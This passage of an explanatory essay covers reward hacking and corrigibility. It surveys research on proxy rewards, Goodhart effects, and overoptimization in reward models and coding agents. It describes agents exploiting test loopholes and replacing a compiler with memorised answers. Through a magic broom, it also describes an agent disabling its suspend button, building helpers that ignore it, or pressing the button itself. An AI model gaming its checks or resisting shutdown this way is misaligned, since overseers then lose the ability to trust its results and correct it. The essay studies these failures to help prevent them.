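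Skalse and colleagues' definition requires more than the right final choice. With the float valve E on the list, the broom and the owner both choose E from {A, B, C, E}, but U_broom is still hackable on that set because it ranks C above B. The definition is this strict because training moves from policy to policy and may stop at any of them, so they want to know whether any improvement in the proxy could make the outcome worse.

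For a finite set of policies, they prove that there is a safe proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the owner does, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. The proof gradually changes the owner's reward and stops when two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. The same method works on the cauldron options, which the owner ranks B first, then A, then C. If the flood penalty in U_human is gradually reduced from 10, C ties with A when the penalty reaches 0.999, because C then scores 0.999 − 0.999 = 0. The resulting proxy has about a tenth of the owner's flood penalty, but it doesn't reverse the order of any two options in {A, B, C}.

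The incomplete goal is no longer safe if the agent can also choose at random. Suppose it follows C with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Under the reduced penalty this mixture scores 0.099, which beats the 0 for doing nothing, but the owner scores it at about −8. The tie between A and C was harmless when the agent had to pick a single option, but mixing a small chance of B with C breaks the tie in favour of the flood.

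Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random, an unhackable pair of rewards must either rank all policies identically or include a constant reward. A policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. The full set of stochastic policies includes such a change because it allows small changes in every direction.

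Ignoring bad policies or allowing only a little randomness doesn't rule out reward hacking, because the remaining set of policies still leaves room for small changes in every direction. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will invariably be hackable with respect to a person's broader values. They suggest limiting the policies the agent can choose from, controlling how hard it optimises, or not relying on reward optimisation at all.

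They also concede that the definition is arguably too strict. It treats both directions of disagreement alike, so a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if it ranks some policy that solves climate change below one that washes dishes well. This isn't a concern, because the robot is very unlikely to come across such a policy while it learns to wash dishes. A hackable reward also doesn't guarantee hacking, since training may never reach the policies on which the two rewards disagree.

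Restricting the set of policies can make the guarantee very narrow. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a learned reward is unhackable on a set of two policies, the best one under that reward and a reference policy. Like knowing that U_broom is safe on {A, B}, this may be useful, but it doesn't cover a third policy.

### Agreement on almost every outcome

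Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study whether an owner could accept a few errors in an agent's values if they matched the owner's nearly everywhere. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function passes a test of similarity to human values, then let it optimise the world with growing power. In the paper's terms, a value function is catastrophic if this process drives expected human value to its lowest possible level, regardless of the starting point or the agent's method of optimisation.

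In their simplest example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | Agent's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with the humans on three of the four settings, but it values the fourth most, and that setting causes a crash. A weak optimiser might do little damage. One that picks settings at random gets an average human value of 0.5. In one of the paper's models of optimisation, the probability of each setting is proportional to e^(kg), where g is the setting's value to the agent and k is the agent's optimisation power. At k = 10 the chance of a crash is about 70%, and it approaches 100% as k grows.

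In a bigger junction, the same fault can occur at an agreement rate much higher than 75%. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, and a test that guarantees agreement on 99.9999% of them still allows one error. If the humans consider no setting perfect, one error is enough, because the setting they like least could get the top score while all the other scores stay the same.

The humans are safer if they regard many outcomes as perfect. A catastrophic function then has to underrate all of those outcomes as well as overrate the worst, so it contains more errors and a less strict test will detect it. This is slightly encouraging for a limited task, where the owner may be equally happy with many ways of getting it done.

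Cross and colleagues also consider a world that varies continuously, with a test that allows small errors everywhere and large errors only rarely. However strict the test is, some catastrophic function passes it. This function matches human values closely almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the worst state. If the spike is thin enough, random sampling will nearly always miss it.

They also consider the type of proxy that Neth said was missing, one that includes every attribute but trades them off at the wrong rate. Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If it weighs the two wrongly, it may serve as many cheap meals as possible and give up on satisfaction completely. But it will waste nothing, so it ends up somewhere on the frontier, where more of one attribute always means less of the other. If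 the owner would accept even the worst point on that frontier, then any proxy of this type will give an acceptable result.

Cross and colleagues prove only that such value functions exist and can pass the test, not that training would produce an agent that prefers train crashes. They say the function with the spike "is not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural functions to be well aligned with human values when the test is strong. The railway agent would also fail immediately if somebody checked the crash setting on purpose. Frequent agreement on randomly chosen cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, and an owner does better to check the disasters they can think of.

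To estimate how likely a catastrophic function is, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each value function. Cross and colleagues point to evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, which might make thin spikes rare. But the usual mathematical measure of simplicity depends on a choice of reference computer, and a different choice can make the probability of any particular function as large or small as we like.

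## Measure how the gap grows with capability

Theorems about incomplete goals show that a bad outcome exists or eventually arrives. An owner also needs to know how soon things go wrong as an agent becomes more capable, which requires experiments. Researchers usually track the gap between the proxy's score for the agent's choice and the true value of that choice to the owner. With U_broom as the proxy and U_human as the true value, the gap is 0 for filling the cauldron and stopping, 10 for endless pouring, and 1,010 for pouring behind a barred door.

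Those gaps exist because Mickey left floods and deaths out of the goal. A gap also appears when a proxy includes everything that matters but is noisy, and that case is simple enough to calculate.

### Selection among noisy estimates

Suppose an item worth $10 to everyone is auctioned, and each bidder guesses its value with some random error and bids that guess. The guesses are right on average, but the winner probably guessed too high. Similarly, when an agent estimates the utility of many actions and takes the one with the highest estimate, it has probably overestimated that action's utility. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

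Yudkowsky's term "Goodhart's curse" combines this with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an agent that optimises a proxy U for the true value V tends to choose options that U overrates. The agent doesn't have to look for errors, because a high U is a sign that U may be too high.

To see how quickly the gap grows, suppose each option's true value V is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is U = V + X, where the error X is drawn independently from the same distribution. U therefore has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.414. The highest of 10 standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the highest proxy score among 10 options averages 1.414 × 1.54 = 2.18. Because V and X have the same distribution, each contributes half of that score on average.

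| Number of options | Average best proxy score | Average true value of that option | Gap | Average true value of the truly best option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The gap and the true value both roughly double between 10 options and 1,000. The owner gets less than the proxy score indicated but still does better with every extra option. Arbital credits Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, with observing that picking the highest proxy score is the best strategy in a case like this. So a growing gap alone doesn't show that more capability does harm; the true value also has to fall.

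The true value of the agent's choice can fall as options are added if its estimates are less accurate for some options than for others. In Arbital's example, five actions are each worth $10, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are each worth −$20, and its estimates of those have a standard deviation of $100. The agent picks one of the bad five about 90% of the time. With thousands of actions of each kind, it would almost always pick a bad one.

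Another way is to give the error a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose an option has a proxy score of 10 or more. If the error is normal, the score most likely comes from about 5 in V and 5 in X, because a single draw of 10 is tens of billions of times rarer than two draws of 5. The average true value of such options is then about 5.1.

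Now suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for every x above 1. One option in 1,000 has an error above 10, but only about three in 10 million have a true value above 5. Nearly all options that score above 10 do so because of error, and their average true value is only about 0.3. For options that score above 100, the average drops to 0.03, so stricter selection now finds options with bigger errors but ordinary true values.

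*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. If the error is independent of the true value V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the options above it approaches the average of all options, so the agent eventually does little better than picking at random. If the error is independent but has a light enough tail, and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

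To find out which kind of error real proxies have, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, neural networks that score a language model's answers as a stand-in for human judgement. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and 16,000 sequences from a chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though one reward model's scores on random text were ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those two models. They also doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of true value.

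In the cauldron example, the error in U_broom isn't independent of the true value, because U_broom overrates exactly the options that flood the room. This dependence leaves the broom's owner worse off than an empty cauldron would, whereas heavy-tailed independent error would only wipe out the gain.

### Agents with more parameters, training or control

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately varied the capability of agents. They wrote a true reward for each of four simulated environments, along with nine flawed proxies in total. They trained agents by trial and error on the proxies, then scored them on the true rewards.

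| Environment | True goal | Proxies that did harm as models grew | Proxies that did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road traffic with some self-driving cars | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises lane changes too little; uses average speed instead of commute time; measures speed only near a merge | Penalises acceleration too little |
| Covid rules in a simulated city | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Ignores political cost | Penalises health cost too little |
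| The Atari game *Riverraid* | Points, with smooth movement | None | Gives smooth movement too little weight; adds a penalty for shooting |
| Insulin for a diabetic patient | Low expected cost, including hospital visits | Counts health risk instead of cost | None |

The main experiment varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks led to a lower true reward. In four of those five cases, the drop was sudden and came with a visibly different strategy. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

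The highway merge is the clearest example. Smaller networks have the self-driving car merge from the ramp, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger networks stop the car on the ramp and leave it there. This raises average speed, because the cars already on the highway greatly outnumber the ones trying to join, but it also raises average commute time, because the passengers on the ramp never arrive. Testing only the smaller networks would not reveal this problem.

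The Covid result is less clear-cut. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored worse on the true reward only because that reward includes the political damage from imposing rules before people can see an outbreak. In the insulin case, the larger network lowered the patient's risk, but its treatment cost more in insulin than it saved in hospital visits. A patient with good insurance might prefer that. In both cases the proxy and the stated goal do conflict, but the outcomes are far less clearly bad than a flooded workshop.

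Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways:

- **Training time:** in *Riverraid*, the true reward first rose with more training and then fell, while the proxy kept rising. The proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, and this was one of the proxies that did no harm when only network size changed.
- **Fineness of actions:** in traffic, they rounded the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.
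- **Quality of observations:** in the Covid simulation, they tested more of the population, so the agent had a better picture of infections. The proxy reward showed no clear trend, and the true reward fell slightly.

In the second and third results, the proxy score barely changed while the true reward got worse, so an owner watching the proxy for trouble would see little sign of the decline.

Harm was far from universal, though. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the *Riverraid* plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected more points by passing checkpoints. Greater skill served both goals. (Some agents did find a bug that freezes the plane at the start of the level, where it survives indefinitely.)

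In most of the harmful cases, the proxy had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even in the behaviour of the fully trained agent, so these proxies were not simply bad measures. Only one traffic proxy had a negative correlation.

These agents were small networks in simulators. One of the traffic agents that Pan and colleagues treated as trustworthy had a single hidden layer of four units. Their study is good evidence that sudden shifts can happen, but it doesn't show how often they happen in the much larger systems people use now.

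### Picking the best of n answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) came closer to the cauldron tables because they could change the number of options and nothing else. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt, a proxy reward model scores them, and the system outputs the one with the highest score. Here n is the number of options, and it can go from 10 to 1,000 without any change to the language model or the reward model.

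The researchers needed a true value to compare with the proxy, and asking people about so many answers would have cost too much. Instead of people, they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which they called the "gold" model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers according to which one the gold model scored higher, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels.

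As n grew, the gold score of the winning answer rose and then fell. The same happened when they trained the language model against the proxy by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. These curves fitted the results:

```
KL = log n − (n − 1)/n        d = √KL

best of n:                R(d) = d (α − β d)
reinforcement learning:   R(d) = d (α − β log d)
```

R is the gain in gold score over the original model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the choice of answers has moved from the original model's. The logarithms are natural, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The first line applies to best of n. In reinforcement learning, researchers measure KL directly.

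KL grows very slowly with the number of options. The distance d, which is the square root of KL, is 1.18 for 10 answers, 1.90 for 100, 2.43 for 1,000 and 3.16 for 60,000. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, so if the curve for a proxy peaked at 100 answers, it would take about 5 million answers to lose the whole gain. A planner that searches deliberately for high scores may lose it in far fewer tries than random sampling.

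Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. That's a better test than fitting a curve to existing data. They couldn't find an equally good formula for the proxy's own score.

The normal-error calculation helps explain the two constants. Independent normal error can slow the rise in true value but can't reverse it, so the fall must have another cause. Gao and colleagues interpret α as reflecting the loss to ordinary noise and attribute most of β to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

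Larger proxies withstood more optimisation, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

However, a larger language model did not make the problem worse. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, and the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results for larger networks, but a larger model doesn't necessarily search harder for the proxy's mistakes, and that search caused the damage. I wouldn't rely heavily on this result, because Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes and were themselves surprised by it.

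### Repeats and exceptions in later models

Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning curve from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The curve fits there too, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n selection suffers from reward hacking when n is large.

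In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with current models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to find out how much the best achievable gold score improves with more data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to determine.

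The peak gain in gold score grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M, following a straight line in √(log M). A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, this curve explains 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for a curve in √M. A curve in plain log M explains 99.0%, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish it from the √(log M) curve for that proxy. For the larger proxies, the test favoured √(log M).

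Aouad and colleagues derive the slow growth from the same kind of model as the table of normal draws. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the data contain no information about the rest, so an agent can't expect to do better than the best of 2M random draws. The best of many normal draws grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. By this reasoning, the number of options worth searching depends on how much data the proxy is based on. An owner who gives the agent a longer list without improving the proxy will eventually gain nothing, and may lose with a real reward model.

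Reinforcement learning can do more damage than sampling. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on contest problems. They rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, and used a complete set to measure its true performance. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, but on the complete tests it peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

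The results from Beigi and colleagues also bear on whether sudden shifts come without warning. At intervals during training, they showed the model fixed solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The model got better at explaining the loopholes about 40 training steps before it began to exploit them regularly. Some versions of the model did well on these questions while exploiting the tests in under 5% of their answers. Twenty steps later, such versions exploited the tests in 37% of their answers.

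Switching to the complete tests reduced exploitation to 3%. When Beigi and colleagues switched back to the flawed tests after 80 steps, the model resumed regular exploitation after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The complete tests had changed which option the model chose, but it could still find the exploit.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that the risks "scale directly with model capabilities". *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against such a simple rule. It gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together as the written specification required. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one.

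Nearly every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden test scores was smaller, but no model eliminated it.

The gap also grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though program length explains only about a fifth of the variation. Further search often improved the visible score without fixing the hidden failures. In one run, the search discarded a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, and replaced it with a table of memorised answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

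That table corresponds to the broom's option C, found by a longer search. But deliberate exploits were rare in Zhao and colleagues' data. Most failures were programs whose parts didn't fit together, and a weak model may write such a program because it can't write a better one. The gap therefore reflects both incompetence and exploitation, and stronger models do better partly because they are more competent.

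More capability seems to help on some tasks and harm on others. Every SpecBench task has an honest solution that passes all the visible tests, so a stronger model can reach the top score without cheating, as the broom can with the float valve. In Pan and colleagues' highway task, stopping the car scores higher than any honest merge, and a better agent is more likely to discover this. An owner should check whether the intended option can reach the proxy's highest score, because if it can't, more capability is likely to make things worse.

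*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a fixed goal leads to catastrophe if the agent is very capable, but to good results if its capability is limited by the right amount. That amount is hard to find. The peak that Gao and colleagues found is a mild version of the same pattern.

### The true measure that every test needs

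Every experiment here compares the proxy with a measure its designers trust more. Pan and colleagues wrote the true reward themselves, Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model, and the two coding studies used better tests. By plotting such a measure alongside the proxy, an owner can see where the true value peaks and stop there. The proxy alone doesn't show this peak, because it usually keeps rising or stays flat while the true value falls.

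Pan and colleagues tried to do without it by giving a detector one agent that people had already judged acceptable and using it to flag others that behaved suspiciously differently. Each detector they report did well in some settings and poorly in others. On the Covid simulation, one scored 45% and another 88%, where guessing scores 50%. Beigi and colleagues' early warning doesn't avoid the problem either, since they needed the complete tests to choose the solutions they asked the model about.

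A trusted measure can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between human labels and what people really want. A labeller may prefer an answer that only looks right. If the gold model makes the same mistakes as its proxies, the measured gap will be smaller than the real one.

The owner can test the broom in a place where a flood does no damage, and measure water on the floor, broken furniture and injuries as well as how full the cauldron is. The owner can then look for the point where a more capable broom fills the cauldron better but makes another measurement worse. This test can miss side effects, because an owner who forgot to include floods in the goal may well also forget to measure water on the floor.

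## Add what the goal leaves out

If an owner tests the broom and finds water on the floor, the obvious fix is to add a penalty for flooding to the goal. This works for the options considered so far. Subtracting 0.01 for a flood lowers the score for endless pouring from 0.999 to 0.989, slightly below the 0.99 for filling the cauldron and stopping. The score for pouring behind a barred door falls to 0.9899, so the same penalty rules out that option too, even though the goal still doesn't mention deaths.

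### Penalties added by hand

A penalty covers only what its author described. Suppose the broom can also build gutters that carry the overflow out of the workshop, and the owner would mind a flood in the cellar or in the neighbour's house as much as one in the workshop. The probabilities in this table are illustrative, and each penalty is 10.

| Option | Chance of a full cauldron | U_broom | U_broom with a penalty for workshop floods | The same with a penalty for cellar floods too | Owner's score |
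| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B: fill the cauldron and stop | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| C: keep pouring | 99.9% | 0.999 | −9.001 | −9.001 | −9.001 |
| F: keep pouring, gutter to the cellar | 99.8% | 0.998 | 0.998 | −9.002 | −9.002 |
| G: keep pouring, gutter to the neighbour's house | 99.7% | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | −9.003 |

The broom starts with C, switches to F after the first penalty and to G after the second. Each penalty lowers the broom's score by 0.001 without helping the owner. The broom could have built the gutters from the start, but C scored higher, so no test of the original goal would have revealed that option.

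According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, when an agent's best option is X and the designer adds a penalty that rules out X, the next-best option is often the one most like X that escapes the penalty. The forum post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the banned behaviour probably scored highly for a reason, and similar behaviour will often score highly for the same reason.

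Arbital's example is an AI that maximises human happiness. Its programmers catch it planning to give people heroin and add a 100-point penalty for giving heroin. It then plans to use cocaine, then a new drug that isn't on the programmers' list, then a separate machine that administers heroin. After further patches it plans to pay humans to administer the heroin, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people take it voluntarily. The programmers penalise that too, and the AI goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage. By the time it discovers that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates, it is capable enough to resist another patch.

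According to Arbital, the pattern depends on three conditions. The agent must search for any option that serves its goal, so that when one is blocked it finds another. The domain must be too complicated for anyone to check all the similar options. In noughts and crosses, a designer can ban the centre square and verify that no other square works the same way, but nobody can do that for every way of moving water. And the designer must be unable to state exactly what is valuable. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't have to keep patching how it evaluates positions.

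A commenter on the entry agrees that "maximise X, minus some ad hoc penalties" looks doomed, as when the owner keeps adding penalties to U_broom, but doubts that anyone reasonable would build such a design. The commenter takes the problem as a reason to avoid explicitly defined goals altogether. The reply is that less explicit designs will probably also end up maximising something over a wide range of options.

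If someone could define a penalty on side effects in general that works, the owner would not have to list them one by one. The machine could also learn the missing terms. In MIRI's transcript of the Google talk, Soares compares this to machine vision, where researchers found it hopeless to describe a cat by hand but fairly easy to build a system that learns to recognise one. A learned goal is still a proxy for what the owner wants, though, and optimising it too hard can make the results worse, as the experiments with reward models showed.

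### A suspend button

An owner who can't list every bad outcome might still try to stop the broom when one begins. In MIRI's transcript of the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky explains why Mickey's attempt to stop the broom produces more brooms, without assuming that the broom has a survival instinct. Extra brooms make it slightly more likely that the cauldron will be full even if something happens to the first broom, which raises the expected score under U_broom.

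Both talks therefore put a suspend button into the goal:

```
U =   1   if the cauldron is full and the button is off
      0   if the cauldron is empty and the button is off
      1   if the broom is suspended and the button is on
      0   otherwise
```

"Suspended" is hard to define. Soares notes that the broom might meet a technical definition while a second agent it built keeps filling the cauldron. Even if the definition has no loopholes, suppose filling the cauldron succeeds 99% of the time and suspending succeeds 99.9% of the time. The broom is then 0.9 percentage points more likely to succeed if the button is on, so it has a reason to press the button itself or provoke the owner into pressing it. If suspending were less reliable than filling, the broom would have a reason to keep the owner away from the button.

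The next attempt adds a balancing term, θ, to make the two cases equally attractive:

```
U_switch =   U_normal          if the button is off
             U_suspend + θ     if the button is on

θ  =  max E[ U_normal | act ]  −  max E[ U_suspend | act ]
```

U_normal is the old U_broom, and U_suspend is 1 if the broom suspends itself and 0 otherwise. With the figures above, θ is 0.99 − 0.999 = −0.009, so the broom's expected utility is 0.99 whether the button is on or off. The broom no longer gains by pressing the button or guarding it.

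The trouble comes from what the broom does beforehand. Take any early action that might affect the button, and let p be the probability that the owner presses the button after it. Let N be the best expected U_normal after that action, and S the best expected U_suspend. θ is then N − S, and the expected value of U_switch is:

```
(1 − p) × N  +  p × (S + N − S)   =   N
```

Both p and S have disappeared, so the broom chooses its early actions exactly as it would if p were 0 and nobody were ever going to press the button.

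For example, the broom could use the button's wire to mend a leaky bucket, which would raise the chance of a full cauldron from 99% to 99.1%. Cutting the wire disables the button, and S falls from 0.999 to 0. But θ rises to make up for the loss, so the broom cuts the wire, because cutting it scores 0.991 and leaving it scores 0.99, however likely the owner is to press the button.

Soares says the combined goal should meet three conditions: the operator can switch between the two functions, the system has no incentive to control which one is active, and the system has an incentive to preserve the operator's ability to switch. The balancing term doesn't meet the third condition. The broom won't sabotage the button on purpose, but it will approve an update that deletes the button as dead code, or it will build helpers that ignore the button. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a similar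 equivalence between making an agent indifferent to an event and making it act as if the event were certain not to happen.

It also matters when the designer calculates the compensation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a naive version that sets the compensation to the value the agent would have expected once it had reached the state with the button. The agent may still go out of its way to avoid that state.

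Yudkowsky's third attempt looks for a policy that is the best response to the probability of a button press that the policy itself produces. (The formula in MIRI's transcript pairs the normal function with the button being on, which seems to be a slip.) Often no such policy exists. A broom that expects a press might prepare for it so visibly that the owner relaxes and doesn't press the button. If it expects no press, it might pour so freely that the owner panics and presses it. In both cases, acting on the expectation makes it wrong. An amended version has solutions, but Yudkowsky calls them odd.

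### Progress on the button since the talks

The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues, introduced the word "corrigible" for agents that accept this sort of correction. Among other things, it requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the button, to neither prevent nor cause a press, and to pursue its normal goal otherwise. Any new agents it builds must also be corrigible. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) restates these requirements. According to *Human Control* (2023), no algorithm had yet met all of them in general, though one approach did in some toy problems.

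*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent that maximises a single reward over time, with later rewards counting for less, can't meet all five requirements across a class of problems in which it can shut itself down or tamper with its reward.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, avoids this problem with an agent that considers only the reward for its current action. The designer first lets the agent refuse a shutdown or a change of goal without penalty, so it gains nothing by working to disable the button. For each action, the agent then receives the score it would have expected had it refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Its best choice is therefore to do what the original goal recommends and accept the correction. Hudson tested this in a simple grid world with two tiles that could send shutdown requests, one through an approved channel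 and the other through an unapproved one. The agent could disable either tile. Agents trained this way usually disabled only the unapproved tile and accepted any shutdown from the other on the way to their target, which agents trained with the other methods almost never did. A test with language models gave broadly similar results.

Even so, Hudson's method wouldn't stop the agent from cutting the wire. It removes the motive for disabling the button, but cutting the wire scores 0.991 for reasons unrelated to the button. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent a shutdown as an unintended side effect, and advises making sure the agent loses at least a little by disrupting the channel for corrections. Passing corrigibility on to new agents also requires a list of the actions that would create incorrigible agents.

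The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes another approach, which is to give an agent no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this can greatly reduce performance. In one of his examples, an agent can extend a game from two steps to five and collect more coins. An agent with no preference about length chooses at random between the short game and the long one, no matter how many coins the long game offers.

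Thorstad also disputes a theorem of Thornley's, which implies that an agent will prevent its own shutdown whenever it prefers the outcome of continuing to run. The theorem leaves out what the agent could learn from a request to stop. An agent that cared about what people want would take the request as a sign that carrying on might be disastrous. The broom can't benefit from this while its goal is U_broom, because a warning about floods doesn't affect the cauldron. The broom would need to be unsure what its owner wants and to care about getting that right.

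### Treat the written goal as evidence

Inverse reward design, the method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried on the lava maps, builds in that uncertainty. They assume that a designer is likely to write a reward to the extent that it produces good behaviour in the setting the designer had in mind. The robot then reasons backwards from the written reward:

1. It considers many candidates for the true reward. Each one is a set of weights on features of the world, such as grass, dirt and lava.
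2. It works out what behaviour the written reward would have produced in the original setting.
3. It calculates how likely the designer would have been to write that reward if a given candidate were the true one. This likelihood is proportional to exp(β × the average value of the behaviour under that candidate), where β is larger for a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate.
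4. It draws a sample of candidates according to these probabilities. In the new setting, it picks the plan whose worst score across the sample is highest.

Suppose the cauldron's owner wrote U_broom with only A (do nothing) and B (fill and stop) in mind, and let β be 10. The broom starts out unsure whether a full cauldron is worth 1 or −1 to the owner, and whether a flood is worth −10, 0 or 10. With only these options, a broom following U_broom fills the cauldron 99% of the time, while one following the opposite goal leaves it empty. An owner who wanted it full is therefore e^9.9, or almost 20,000, times as likely to have written U_broom as one who wanted it empty. Neither A nor B causes a flood, so the written goal is no evidence of what a flood is worth to the owner, and the three flood values remain equally likely.

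The broom now discovers C. The method plans for the worst case because, if the broom averaged over the possible flood values, they would cancel out, C would score 0.999, and the workshop would flood as before. Nearly all the candidates the method samples will reward a full cauldron, and if one of them also scores a flood at −10, C's worst score is −9.001. B scores 0.99 under every flood value, so the broom picks B.

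Worst-case planning can also fail, because its answer depends on which value of each feature counts as zero. If the broom tracked dryness instead of flooding, with the same three possible weights, B would score 0.99 − 10 at worst and C would still score 0.999, so the broom would flood the workshop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by measuring features relative to their average in the training setting. The workshop was always dry in training, so a dry floor counts as 0 and a wet one as a departure, and the broom again avoids flooding it.

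Some lava experiments were harder than the one with a ready-made label for lava. In one, each type of terrain produced a noisy pattern of 50 measurements. The designer's reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the robot learned to predict this reward from the measurements using 1,000 examples of these familiar terrains. Inverse reward design worked about as well as it had in the simple version, though the robot had not been given any way to recognise lava. It did less well when the designer first trained a classifier to sort terrain into the three familiar types. Robots that took the reward literally also did worse in this version, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

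Another version imitated reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings throughout training, but on the test map one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A robot that used inverse reward design headed for a target that both sensors identified.

The tests used small simulated maps and a simulated designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several other limits. The robot has to solve a planning problem many times, which is slow in a complex environment. The rewards are simple weighted sums, and the method can't be expected to work unless one of the candidates is close to the true reward. They also assume that designers make one simple kind of error, whereas people may be wrong in systematic ways.

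The method also needs to know which setting the goal was written for. It allows for the owner not having considered situations absent from that setting, but not for the owner overlooking ones that were present. If floods had been possible during testing and the owner had kept U_broom anyway, the broom would conclude that the owner probably doesn't mind floods.

Later methods get more evidence from the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues have the system ask the designer to choose between reward functions, picking the questions it expects to reveal most about the true reward. This substantially outperformed the original method in their test environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines them as evidence about the true reward.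 The cauldron's owner could write one goal for the yard and another for the workshop, where it would be natural to mention the floor.

### How much a safe goal must specify

A penalty, an answer to a question and a second written goal all give the broom more information about what the owner wants. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a fixed goal must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it.

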